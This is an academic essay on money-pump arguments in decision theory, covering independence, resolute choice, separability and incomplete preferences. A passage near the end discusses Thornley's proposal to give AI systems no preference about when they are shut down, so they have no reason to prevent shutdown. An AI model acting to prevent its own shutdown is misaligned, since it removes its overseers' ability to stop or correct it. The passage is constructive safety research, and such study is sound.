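Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. By the first premise, she might face a decision tree that gives her a choice between X and Y with probability p and Z otherwise. By the second, she would choose X, so her plan gives her X with probability p and Z otherwise. By the third, she would choose this prospect directly over the one with Y in place of X. She therefore prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the other outcomes are the same, which is the independence axiom. Hammond derives a complete and transitive ranking from the same premises, so adding continuity is enough to get expected utility.

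Ihor accepts the proof but denies that it shows independence is necessary for avoiding exploitation. He is right that an agent who always carries out her plans can't be led into paying a fee for nothing, even if she violates the second premise, as Vera's third way through the tree shows. The dispute is therefore over whether choosing that way is rational.

Johanna Thoma objects that the second and third premises rest on different ideas of what it is to choose well. One is that an agent should always bring about whichever of the prospects still open she now most prefers. The other is that she should do well by her preferences over the prospects open at the start. Neither idea supports both premises. Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that we can accept both ideas. If Vera can't satisfy both, he says, the fault is in her preferences, since people who maximise expected utility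 never face the conflict. This reply will persuade only someone who already accepts both ideas.

He also replaces the third premise with a weaker one, that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. Vera violates this requirement if she uses foresight.

### Gustafsson's argument

Gustafsson's 2020 argument works against Theo as well. It uses a tree that starts with the toss of a fair coin. After heads, the agent can have B for free or A for a small fee. After tails, she can have C for free or D for the same fee. Theo prefers A to B and D to C, so if the fee is only $1 he will pay it after either result. His overall chances are then as follows:

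| Prize | Theo pays after either result | Theo never pays |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5% | 5% |
| $1 million | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing | 45% | 45% |
| Fee | $1 | None |

He has paid $1 for exactly the chances he could have had for free. To show that his preferences are irrational, Gustafsson assumes four requirements of rationality:

1. If an agent prefers X to Y, she still prefers X after some small reduction in all its payoffs.
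2. If each payoff of one gamble has a better and equally probable counterpart in another gamble, she prefers the other gamble.
3. At no point that she might reach does she follow a plan if she prefers the prospect of another plan then available.
4. Rational preferences never force anyone, in any possible situation, to violate a requirement of rationality.

The first requirement guarantees that there is a fee low enough for Theo to pay. By the third, he must pay it after heads and after tails, because in both cases he prefers what the fee buys. But by the second, he prefers never paying to paying whichever way the coin lands, so before the toss the third requirement forbids the plan of paying in both cases. He can't satisfy the third requirement at all three points, so by the fourth his preferences are irrational.

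Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts a stronger version of the second requirement, so it does not beg the question against people who are sensitive to risk. The first requirement is also modest, so a defender of Allais preferences has to reject the third or the fourth.

Before the toss, Theo's favourite plan is to take A after heads and C after tails, which scores 0.308 by his rule. Taking B and D scores 0.307, and both plans in the table score 0.305, ignoring the fee. If he could hold to his favourite plan, he would choose C over D after tails. So in this tree even a resolute Theo would not act on both of his Allais preferences.

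To argue against Vera, Gustafsson needs only the last two requirements and the tree without the fee. The third requirement forbids her from planning, before the draw, to take the million and from gambling at the later choice, so she violates it whatever she would do.

These arguments rule out only strict reversals, which isn't enough to establish expected utility theory. Gustafsson shows this with a deliberately implausible rule that divides outcomes into good, neutral and "cancelling" ones. A gamble's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. This ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and it never produces the reversals that trap Vera and Theo. Someone who follows it prefers a good outcome to a neutral one. But if each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, they are indifferent between the two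 gambles, because both have a value of zero.

Gustafsson excludes such indifference by turning it into a reversal. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between a chance of X and the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. Now suppose X is replaced with a slightly worse version that she still prefers to Y. She values a chance of that version less than the same chance of X, so she must prefer the chance of Y to it, and her preferences reverse as Vera's do. This step relies on transitivity and a stronger dominance requirement, and the full argument also needs completeness, to exclude agents who have no preference between the two mixtures.

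### Where agglomeration comes in

All these arguments have the same outline: each step the agent takes accords with their preferences, the steps together are dominated or otherwise forbidden, and so the preferences are irrational. Such arguments seem to rely on the assumption that rational steps form a rational whole, which would be a version of the agglomeration principle. Whether an argument relies on this assumption depends on how many steps the agent takes, and on whether the agent's preferences *require* each step or merely *allow* it.

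When Vera uses foresight and pays to lock in the gamble, she makes only one choice, so there is nothing to agglomerate. The complaint is that she could have had the gamble for free by following a plan that she knew she wouldn't carry out.

Theo must plan for two choices, one after heads and one after tails, and his preferences require him to pay in both. By the obligation form, he is then required to follow the plan of paying after either result, but he is also required *not* to follow it, which is a contradiction. The argument could do without the obligation form. Anyone who rejects it, as Bernard Williams did, must still admit that a person with two conflicting obligations can't do everything he ought to do. By Gustafsson's fourth requirement, rational preferences never put anyone in that position.

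As with Nora's bets, the obligation form holds only if one assesses all the obligations over the same set of options. Theo's requirement to pay after tails comes from the two options he has left at that point, while the ban on paying after either result comes from the four plans he had before the toss. A defender of Theo can say that his later requirements, like Nora's, hold only for the smaller set of options. To answer this, Gustafsson needs what he calls *decision-tree separability*, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. Hammond's second premise is the same requirement. The argument against Theo therefore depends mainly on separability.

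Separability is much more plausible than judging every bet on its own. It would require Nora to ignore only results that can no longer happen. If she has taken the coin bet and the coin has not landed, she could still lose $100. Separability lets her count that possible loss, so she refuses the die bet and keeps only the coin bet.

The permission form applies when an agent's preferences allow each step but do not require it. The man who is indifferent between any two options that differ by less than $10 is an example. Suppose two sellers, one after the other, each offer him a $6 subscription that he will never use. He may accept or refuse each one. If he accepts both, he loses $12, and he prefers accepting neither. But his preferences do not require him to accept both.

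Criticising him requires what Gustafsson calls the *principle of rational decomposition*. If an agent's preferences and degrees of belief are not irrational, but her sequence of choices is, then at least one of those choices is irrational. Equivalently, if her preferences, degrees of belief and individual choices are not irrational, neither is the sequence. This is a permission form for choices made in sequence. It avoids the usual counterexamples because whether a choice is irrational depends on the choices already made. Once Susan has cut the blue wire, for example, cutting the red one is wrong. Gustafsson defends the principle by asking how a ban on a sequence could guide someone who does nothing irrational at any moment.

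That is a good defence, but the principle implies only that either the man's preferences or one of his purchases is irrational. Anyone who concludes that the preferences are irrational must first show that neither purchase is. Money pumps against gaps in preference usually have this permissive structure too.

| Case | Steps | Version of agglomeration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vera pays to lock in the gamble | One, required | None |
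| Theo pays after heads or after tails | Two, each required | At most the obligation form |
| The man buys two subscriptions | Two, each merely allowed | The permission form for sequences |

The essay *Rational choice* builds a permission form into its definition of rationality, under which a person's choices are rational if and only if she would accept, in a single choice from all the outcomes, any outcome she could reach by permitted steps. In one example, a guest always takes the larger of two amounts of wine, but given a choice of none, one or two glasses, she would choose one. Her host offers her a glass and, if she accepts, a second. She will end up with none or two, not the one she wanted. The essay defends the definition on the grounds that such a guest can see for herself that something is wrong. If she has foresight, she will agree in advance to a limit of one glass.

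The definition is weaker than Hammond's third premise because it does not require that an agent be able to reach every outcome she would accept, and it allows some cyclic preferences. Vera would agree to bind herself too. Her defenders dispute that this shows a fault in her preferences.

### Holding to the plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended *resolute* choice, in which an agent adopts the best plan and carries it out even if it includes later choices she would not have made without the plan. A resolute Vera refuses the organiser's offer and gambles if she gets the chance.

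Gustafsson's book contains a detailed reply. If Vera still prefers the million when she reaches the choice, following the plan means choosing against her own preference, which seems irrational. If adopting the plan has changed her preference, she has avoided the problem only by giving up the preferences she was supposed to be defending. Saying that adopting the plan makes her *unable* to take the million doesn't help either, because the ability to bind herself would be a further option at the start, which the original tree doesn't contain. An organiser could also charge her for it.

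Vera might care about keeping to her plans. Gustafsson finds this irrational too, since having made a decision is no reason to stick to it when the reasons for it no longer apply. This is his least convincing reply, because Vera can deny that her reasons no longer apply. She planned to gamble because D is better than C, and she may think that this comparison still matters after the draw.

Ihor answers the dilemma by describing agents whose preferences concern the whole course of events from the start, so that they never want to deviate. His example comes from ergodicity economics, which ranks gambles by how fast wealth grows over time. Such an agent adopts the betting strategy with the highest long-run growth and prefers to continue with it at every step.

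The commenters found two problems with the example. One pointed out that *any* agent who carries out her plans fits this description, including one who maximises expected utility. Ihor would need a case where the agent sticks to her plan even though she would deviate if she considered a later choice afresh, and he doesn't give one. Another noted that when gains and losses multiply, someone who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth bets in the same way, and she obeys independence. Ihor replied that the two agents bet differently when gains and losses add, because his then ranks bets by expected wealth. But ranking bets by expected wealth is also a way of maximising expected utility. His agent uses a different utility function in each environment but obeys independence within each, so the example doesn't show that a resolute agent can reasonably violate independence.

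The first commenter also asked why anyone who objects to being money-pumped should accept resolute choice. At the later choice, a resolute agent passes up an option she prefers. This leaves her worse off by her own preferences, which is what is supposed to be wrong with paying the fee. The objection succeeds if Vera prefers the million at that point. If she prefers to gamble because of the risk she has already run, she doesn't need resolve to do it.

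### Counting risks that are over

The economist Mark Machina took this second view in 1989, rejecting separability. He argued that people who violate independence should not treat a later choice as a fresh problem, because risks they have already faced can still matter to them. When Vera reaches her choice, she should still compare an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million. She then gambles, as planned, and has no reason to pay a fee.

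In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose herself. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. She would be wrong to see this as a new decision and toss again, because it still matters that Benjamin could have won.

Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail's getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly. If the outcomes include this difference, the mother can ignore the parts of the tree that are behind her. To stop people from explaining away every violation like this, he counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Fairness passes this test, but he thinks the mere fact that Vera once faced an 89% chance of getting nothing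 does not, because by the time she chooses it is like a cost she can't recover.

An appeal to disappointment might succeed. Thornley suggests that getting nothing feels worse to someone who had only a 1% chance of getting nothing. If so, B's worst outcome is worse than D's, and people with Allais preferences need not violate independence. The same idea applies to Vera's decision tree. If she refuses the offer and then gambles, ticket 1 leaves her with nothing after she has turned down a certain million. If she pays $100 to lock in the gamble, she never has the million to turn down, so she avoids that regret and paying is no longer dominated.

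Ihor complains that this makes independence impossible to violate, since one can always redescribe the outcomes. The complaint is fair against someone who allows every redescription, but Gustafsson's test is meant to prevent that. To check whether disappointment explains the pattern, one commenter suggested giving the prizes to a charity and never telling the chooser the result. A reader replied that they would still choose A and D. If many people would do the same, they would be violating independence without the excuse of disappointment.

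Ihor also argues for Allais preferences on the grounds that a large safety net makes it sensible to take more risk elsewhere. As a commenter observed, people with Allais preferences do the opposite: they play safe when tickets 12–100 pay $1 million and gamble when those tickets pay nothing. Nor does a $1 million prize on tickets 12–100 protect someone who draws ticket 1.

### Denying that sequences can be irrational

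Brian Hedden rejects a different part of the argument. He holds that a person's options at any moment are only the decisions she can make then, and that only options can be rational or irrational. A sequence of choices is not an option, so he concludes that it can't be irrational, however badly it turns out.

This objection applies to Vera's fee. Before the draw, she can decide whether to pay, but she can't decide to refuse and then gamble, because her later self will make the second choice and will take the million. Her options are therefore to pay, or to refuse and later take the million, and paying is better by her own preferences.

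Gustafsson discusses an objection of this kind and grants that Vera's choice may be rational given her preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves. The free gamble is unavailable to her only because of what she would prefer later.

The reply has some force, but preferences that stand between an agent and a better result can't always be irrational. Eve's preferences over apple pieces can be represented by utilities and involve no risk. Yet Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if she can't bind herself, she must take every piece and be expelled. Gustafsson has an answer for a similar endless series in which refusing any offer ends the series. If the agent expected to accept all the later offers and lose, she would refuse the first, so she can't be required to accept them all. But refusing a piece of apple does not end Satan's offers. If Eve is going to take infinitely many others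 anyway, refusing one only means going without that piece.

Gustafsson suggests limiting some of his requirements to situations with finitely many alternatives, which would exclude Eve and keep Vera. This is reasonable, but it means conceding that exploitation is not always a sign of irrationality. *Money Pump with Foresight* questions whether exploitation is a sign of irrationality even in simpler cases.

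Critics can also accept these arguments' conclusions about decision trees but deny that they affect one-off choices. In the forum debate, a commenter held that money pumps may constrain "patterns of choices over some sequences" but give an agent no guidance about what to choose elsewhere. Gustafsson's fourth requirement is meant to answer this objection. He argues that whether someone's preferences are rational should not depend on whether she is lucky enough never to meet an exploiter. This is a good answer to someone who would pay Vera's fee if she ever got the offer. But someone who would refuse it and then gamble does not owe her safety to luck, so anyone who calls her irrational must still show that gambling at that point would be irrational.

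## Choosing in sequence with incomplete preferences

Gustafsson assumes that the agent can compare every pair of prospects when he argues for the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so he needs a separate argument that rational preferences are complete. In that argument, the agent makes a series of choices without ever acting against a preference, but still ends up worse off.

### Leaving a job and coming back

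A law firm has offered Clara a job with a $1,000 signing bonus (A), and an orchestra has offered her a place (B). She has no preference between the two careers, and $1,000 more or less for either wouldn't give her one. If she joins the orchestra, the firm will offer her the job again, but without the bonus (A-minus). She knows all this in advance.

| Choice | Options | Clara's preference |
|---|---|---|
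| First | Firm with bonus, or orchestra | None |
| Second, if she joined the orchestra | Orchestra, or firm without bonus | None |

She may join the orchestra, and once there she may go back to the firm. If she does both, she ends up at the firm without the bonus, when she could have had the bonus by staying. This can't happen to someone whose preferences are complete and transitive. If such a person had no preference between the firm with the bonus and the orchestra, she would be indifferent between them. She would therefore prefer the orchestra to the firm without the bonus and would refuse to go back.

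Clara's case is a counterexample to the permission form for sequences, at least if it is irrational to throw away $1,000. It is not yet a counterexample to the conditional form, which covers her first step only if that step is permissible *whether or not* she later goes back. It may not be permissible if she is going to go back, because then joining the orchestra does nothing but cost her the bonus.

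A slightly larger case, with the same structure as an example in Yan's *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, does refute the conditional form. Suppose both jobs come with a bonus, and whichever employer Clara turns down will make her a second offer without the bonus.

| | Keep the first job | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the firm first | Firm with bonus | Orchestra without bonus |
| Choose the orchestra first | Orchestra with bonus | Firm without bonus |

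Clara's two acts are choosing the orchestra first and switching. Choosing the orchestra first is permissible whether or not she switches, because she has no preference between the two jobs with bonuses or between the two without. Switching is permissible whichever job she chose first, because a bonus on one job doesn't make her prefer it to the other. But if she does both, she ends up at the firm without the bonus, when doing neither would have got her the same job with it. The proof of the conditional form doesn't apply to her, because it assumes complete preferences.

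### The money pump for completeness

Ruth Chang suggested Clara's first tree in 1997, and Gustafsson uses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend completeness. Since Clara's preferences allow the loss but don't require it, the argument has to run roughly as follows:

1. Joining the orchestra and then going back is irrational, because she knowingly gives up $1,000 for nothing.
2. Neither choice is irrational on its own, because neither goes against a preference among the options she has at the time.
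3. If an agent's preferences and individual choices are not irrational, neither is her sequence of choices.
4. So Clara's preferences are irrational.

Step 3 applies the permission form of agglomeration to sequences of choices. Someone who thinks incomplete preferences can be rational could reject this step, deny that the sequence is irrational, or deny that both choices are permissible.

Gustafsson gives another version in which the agent's preferences are supposed to force the loss. It relies on a principle of precaution: an agent should avoid a situation in which she might permissibly end up worse off and could not end up better off. But Clara will make the later choice herself, so if she is confident that she won't go back to the firm, she has nothing to guard against.

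### Yan's three principles

Yan argues that three attractive principles can't all be true:

- Money pumps: where no risk is involved, it is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will turn out worse than another available series than to make one without this defect.
- Parts: if one series of choices is more rational than another, some of the choices in it must be more rational too.
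- Availability: where only the value of the options matters, choosing one is more rational than choosing another only if some difference in value between the options now available favours it.

The proof compares two histories that end in the same choice, between the orchestra and the firm, neither with a bonus.

| What Clara has already done | Choice she now faces | More rational, by the money-pump principle |
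|---|---|---|
| Turned down the firm with a bonus for the orchestra | Orchestra or firm | Stay at the orchestra |
| Turned down the orchestra with a bonus for the firm | Orchestra or firm | Stay at the firm |

In the first history, switching would leave her at the firm without the bonus she could have had, so the series that ends in switching is less rational than the one that ends in staying. Both series start with the same choice, so by the principle about parts, staying at the orchestra must be the more rational choice now. By the principle about availability, some difference in value must then favour the orchestra. The second history shows in the same way that a difference in value favours the firm. But the two jobs and their terms are identical in both histories. The proof works whether the gap is due to ignorance, vagueness or some special relation between the two careers.

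Yan would give up the principle about money pumps. An alternative is to judge a series separately from its parts, so that going back to the firm is a rational choice for Clara but completes an irrational series. If there is no overall verdict on whether she should go back, she has conflicting assessments and no way to settle them. If the verdict always follows the single choice, judging the series makes no difference to what she should do. If it sometimes follows the series, options she no longer has affect what she should do now, which violates the principle about availability. Yan regards that as a form of the sunk cost fallacy.

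To explain why the money-pump principle is false, Yan imagines two parents who want the same things for their child. One picks an option and the other decides whether to keep it or switch. Neither can improve the result given what the other does, because the two options still open to that parent are not comparable. So they may end up with a worse result than they could have reached together, though neither made a mistake. Yan thinks the same is true of one person choosing at two times, and compares the case to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

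The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is strained, because a parent who keeps the first choice gives up nothing by their own preferences, whereas a prisoner who cooperates gives up something she wants. If the second parent knows what the first one picked, they can easily avoid the bad result, and it seems fair to criticise them if they don't. Yan concedes in a note that gaps in preferences never *force* anyone to lose, and that this might tempt us to think that someone who does lose is less rational.

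### The holiday puzzle

In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley tries to explain what is wrong with the losing sequence while still allowing gaps in preferences. In his example, which comes from Brian Hedden, one box contains tickets for a safari and another contains tickets for a scuba holiday. On Monday a traveller must put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday she takes one box. She has no preference between the holidays, even when $50 is added to one of them.

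If she puts the money with the safari on Monday, her choice on Tuesday is between the safari with $50 and the scuba holiday without. She prefers neither, so she may apparently take the scuba holiday. But she could have had the same holiday with $50 by putting the money in the other box. Bradley finds that three claims conflict:

- Preferences can have gaps.
- An option is permissible if no available alternative is preferred to it.
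- Taking the box without the money is impermissible.

He rejects the second claim, which is half of the usual definition of permission. He keeps the other half, that an option is impermissible if the agent prefers an available alternative. He also accepts that an option is permissible if it is at least as good as every alternative. Some options are not worse than any alternative but are not at least as good as all of them, and he says the agent's preferences do not determine whether these are permissible.

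To see how the puzzle arises, consider the complete rankings that agree with the preferences she does have. Ignoring ties, and assuming that the money doesn't change which holiday a ranking favours, there are four:

| Ranking, best first | Best plan on Monday | Best box on Tuesday, if the money is with the safari |
|---|---|---|
| Scuba + $50, safari + $50, scuba, safari | Scuba + $50 | Safari |
| Scuba + $50, scuba, safari + $50, safari | Scuba + $50 | Scuba |
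| Safari + $50, scuba + $50, safari, scuba | Safari + $50 | Safari |
| Safari + $50, safari, scuba + $50, scuba | Safari + $50 | Safari |

On Monday, the plan of putting the money with the safari and then taking the scuba holiday is not best on any of the four rankings. On Tuesday, taking the scuba holiday is best on the second ranking, because that ranking's top option is no longer available. Each of the traveller's two choices is best on some ranking when it is made, but no single ranking favours both. Permissions fail to combine here for much the same reason as in von Wright's logic, where two acts can each be part of a permitted combination even though no permitted combination contains both.

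Robbie Williams and Sarah Moss suggest that the agent settles on one of her rankings when she chooses, and then sticks to it. On this view, a traveller who puts the money with the safari then prefers the safari. Bradley objects that this requires her attitudes to change too much. The view also rules out a good compromise that comes second on every ranking.

Bradley's own solution develops Chang's idea that whether one may choose either of two such options depends on one's other choices. He distinguishes *choosing* for a reason from *picking* when reasons don't settle the matter, as a shopper does with identical soup cans. No way of picking among identical cans is open to rational criticism, but Bradley thinks that some ways of picking between options that one's preferences don't compare are better than others. By putting the money with the safari, the traveller commits herself to taking the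 safari, just as someone who asserts a claim is committed to its logical consequences, even those she hasn't thought of. She needn't have made a conscious plan or acquired a new preference. On Tuesday she has to pick somehow, and honouring the commitment doesn't go against her preferences. A policy of honouring such commitments keeps her from throwing money away.

Bradley doesn't say how strong the commitment is. If it only counts in favour of the safari, taking the scuba holiday may still be permissible, and he hasn't fully established the third claim. If it requires the safari, he must answer Yan's objection about sunk costs.

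### Two rules for avoiding the loss

Elliott Thornley proposes a simple policy for agents with gaps: never choose an option that is worse than one you turned down earlier. In Clara's first tree it works like this:

1. At the start, she may stay with the firm or join the orchestra.
2. If she joins the orchestra, she has turned down the firm with the bonus.
3. The firm without the bonus is worse than that, so she refuses to go back.

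Clara ends up with A or B, never A-minus. If her preferences are transitive and she can predict her own choices, the policy never makes her act against a preference. It could do so only if it ruled out going back to the firm when the orchestra was even worse. But then both remaining options would be worse than the one she had turned down, so she would have had no reason to turn it down.

Under this policy, the agent considers only the past. Suppose instead that the firm would offer Clara double the bonus to win her back (A-plus). If she never leaves, she ends up with A when she could have had A-plus. Thornley's fuller version, the Caprice Rule, also covers this case. The agent rules out every series of choices that leads to something worse than another available series would, and picks freely among the rest. Clara must then leave the firm, after which she may go back for the larger bonus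 or stay with the orchestra. John Wentworth had earlier suggested making a trade only if one prefers the new option.

| Tree | Any permissible step | Trade only for something preferred | Caprice Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then A-minus | A, B or A-minus | A | A or B |
| A, then B, then A-plus | A, B or A-plus | A | B or A-plus |

If Clara is unsure whether the firm will make a second offer, she can treat leaving as a gamble. Say there is a 50% chance that it will offer her double the bonus, and that she would accept. Leaving then gives her an even chance of A-plus or B. A critic of Thornley's argued that staying must be a mistake, since leaving can't turn out worse than A and might turn out better. Thornley replied that this reasoning goes round in a circle. If a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better must always be preferred, then Clara must prefer:

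- B to a gamble between B-minus and A-plus;
- that gamble to A;
- A to a gamble between A-minus and B-plus;
- and that gamble to B.

He therefore allows her to stay with A unless she prefers the gamble as a whole.

Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves general results about a similar rule. It is based on *strong maximality*, a test from Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent first discards every option that is worse than another. If she finds any remaining option exactly as good as a discarded one, she discards that too, and so on. Under Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, a plan is permissible at a given point if it passes this test among the plans still available, and if no other such plan was better than it at an earlier point. In the tree where both jobs come with a bonus, this gives:

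| Where Clara is | Results still available | Pass the test now | Permissible under the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A, B, A-minus, B-minus | A, B | A, B |
| Chose the firm | A, B-minus | A, B-minus | A |
| Chose the orchestra | B, A-minus | B, A-minus | B |

Petersen needs to assume only that preferences are *Suzumura consistent* rather than transitive, meaning they contain no cycle in which the agent finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. An agent with such preferences can never be *forced* into a sure loss in a decision tree without chance events, even if she looks only one step ahead.

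To avoid losses that her preferences merely allow, she needs foresight and the full rule. In a tree without chance events, she can then reach exactly the results that passed the test at the start. In trees with chance events, a plan that was permissible at the start remains so as she carries it out, provided that no event's probability depends on what she plans to do afterwards. This holds without that condition if she works backwards from the last choice. Strong maximality alone does not guarantee such results, even for an agent who works backwards. All these theorems assume that her preferences don't change over time.

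So people with incomplete preferences don't have to lose money. The theorems don't show that following such a rule is rational, and Gustafsson can object that the rule violates separability, since it makes Clara's choice at the orchestra depend on an offer she can no longer accept.

### Options that are no longer available

Adam Elga objects to planning on these grounds. A traveller who is simply offered the safari with $50 or the scuba holiday without it may take either. She shouldn't lose that freedom just because she put the money in the box herself, since her options and preferences are the same. Bradley argues that it doesn't help to count "scuba after putting the money with the safari" as a separate outcome, because it differs from plain scuba only in its history, and for anyone who accepts separability that is no reason to rank it differently.

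Yan's version of the objection uses the economist's example of a half-built canal. If Hillary would not think it worth completing a natural channel of the same shape, the money she has already spent digging is no reason to finish the canal. Similarly, the bonus Clara turned down is gone whichever job she takes now.

But counting her past spending makes Hillary choose something worse than an available alternative, whereas counting the bonus only settles a choice that Clara's preferences left open. Yan accepts this difference and allows Clara to use her past as a tie-breaker, as she might use a coin, but denies that she is *required* to. If finishing the canal and abandoning it were equally good, Hillary could finish it because she had started, but it would not be irrational for her to abandon it.

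This concession seems enough to answer the money pump. If Clara may follow Thornley's policy, a rational agent with gaps can always avoid the loss without acting against any preference. By contrast, Vera, whose Allais preferences led her to pay for a gamble she could have had for free, can keep to her plan only by taking the gamble when she would rather have the certain million. If Clara ignores the policy and loses the bonus, either she has done nothing irrational, as Yan holds, or her mistake was in her last choice, as Bradley holds, and her preferences are not at fault on either view.

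### Whether the gaps survive

John Wentworth and David Lorell think that an agent with gaps in its preferences will tend to get rid of them. In their example, they share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others.

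Suppose Wentworth and Lorell are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They will get one chance to swap mushroom for anchovy, and then one to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they make neither swap, because Wentworth blocks the first and Lorell blocks the second. Now suppose they agree beforehand that Wentworth will give up his veto, and that Lorell will toss a coin and give up his own veto if it lands heads.

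| Final topping | With vetoes | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 50% | 0% |
| Anchovy | 50% | 50% |
| Pepperoni | 0% | 50% |

The deal moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both men prefer to mushroom, and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. Once the coin has landed, their joint choices fit a single ranking. After heads, pepperoni comes first, then anchovy, then mushroom, and after tails, pepperoni and anchovy tie for first. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like this one in their preferences have an incentive to commit to complete ones.

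Thornley replies that the gain comes from the veto rule, under which the pair judge each swap on its own. If they followed the Caprice Rule and foresaw both swaps, they would never end up with mushroom. Wentworth objects that real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. But an agent can plan with probabilities, as Clara did, and completing its preferences helps a short-sighted agent only if some opportunities are more likely than others. Suppose such an agent must choose between A and B. There is a ½ chance that choosing B would lead to an offer of A-plus, and a ½ chance that choosing A would lead to an offer of B-plus. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing a better version of what it chose is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, so committing to a ranking of A and B doesn't change that chance.

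The rules might also erode the gaps, since each choice excludes some later ones. Petersen replies that we should distinguish what an agent does from what its preferences require. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict that it will eat, but it was free to go either way. Petersen argues that an agent keeps its initial freedom as long as it foresees its options. It can lose some freedom when an offer takes it by surprise. If Clara turned down the firm with the bonus and never expected to hear from it again, under the rule she would still have to refuse a late offer without the bonus.

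Petersen proves that this effect has a limit. Suppose Clara can compare any two law jobs and any two orchestra jobs, but no law job with an orchestra job. However many surprises she meets, the rule never requires her to choose the best law job over the best orchestra job, or the reverse. More generally, when options fall into groups like these, the rule always leaves her a free choice among at least one option from each group.

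An agent's pattern of choices over many runs can reveal a gap in its preferences, even though, as critics who care only about behaviour point out, any single run could also have come from an agent with complete preferences. For example, the agent may always choose A-plus over A, but vary in whether it chooses B over either of them. A real weakness, which Thornley concedes, is that such an agent has no particular reason to protect its gaps. If it came to prefer A to B, it would never make a choice that is worse by its current preferences.

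This matters for Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that let people shut them down. He would give a system no preference between outcomes that differ in when someone shuts it down, so that it has no reason to spend resources on causing or preventing a shutdown. The proposal works only if these gaps in the system's preferences last and the system can still act competently with them, though the gaps alone would not make it safe to shut down.

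### Gaps and gambles

Chance can take the place of Clara's second choice. Caspar Hare described a puzzle of this kind in 2010, which philosophers call *opaque sweetening*. Clara must choose between two gambles on the same coin toss:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Firm | Orchestra |
| Sweetened | Orchestra with bonus | Firm with bonus |

However the coin lands, she will have no preference between what the two gambles give her, so it seems permissible to take the plain one. But suppose we swap heads and tails in the sweetened gamble, so that it gives her the job at the firm plus a bonus on heads and the orchestra job plus a bonus on tails. It is now better than the plain gamble either way. Since she doesn't care which side of the coin gives her which job, she should prefer the sweetened gamble in its original form too.

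The argument for the plain gamble is that taking it is permissible if the coin lands heads and permissible if it lands tails, so it is permissible now. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson reject this way of combining permissions across states of the world. They hold that a rational agent must prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers.

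*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) presents a puzzle that remains even if we agree with them. A collector loves marbles and matchsticks, but for different reasons. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk as such. Let (4, −2) mean gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. She has no preference between (4, −2) and keeping what she has, or between (−2, 4) and keeping what she has. In Lederman's "Hard Game", she gets (4, −2) if a coin lands heads and (−2, 4) if it lands tails. The puzzle is whether she should prefer playing to not playing.

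It seems that she shouldn't, since she doesn't prefer either prize to what she has. Lederman calls the principle behind this answer *Negative Dominance*: an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some prize in the first to some prize in the second. But he proves that independence leads to the opposite answer:

1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is exactly as good to her as no change, because only matchsticks are at stake and the average is zero. The same goes for (0, 4) or (0, −4).
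2. By independence, equal chances of all four prizes are also exactly as good as no change.
3. Improve two of the prizes, replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4). She prefers this new gamble to no change.
4. Two of its prizes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is exactly as good as (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles, so an even chance of them is exactly as good as (4, −2).
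5. By independence, the new gamble is exactly as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game.

She must therefore prefer the Hard Game to no change, which violates Negative Dominance. Swapping heads and tails helped in Hare's puzzle but doesn't here, because neither prize is better than what she has on heads or what she has on tails.

We can see how this happens by representing her preferences with several utility functions, each with a different exchange rate between marbles and matchsticks. She prefers one option to another when the first has higher utility on every function.

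| Value of a marble, in matchsticks | Heads: (4, −2) | Tails: (−2, 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.2 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | −2 | 10 | 4 |

The two functions rank each prize differently, but the game has the higher expected utility under both. An agent like this satisfies independence but doesn't maximise the expectation of any single utility function. So an argument that establishes independence but not completeness isn't enough to justify maximising expected utility.

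Lederman also has a new objection to the reasoning that permits Hare's plain gamble. Suppose that in one gamble the collector loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, and in another she loses two marbles on heads and wins four marbles on tails. She values the first the same as no change and the second the same as a free marble, so she should prefer the second. Yet however the coin lands, she has no preference between the two gambles' outcomes. Combining permissions across states would therefore allow her to take the first gamble, even though she knows exactly what each gamble is worth to her.

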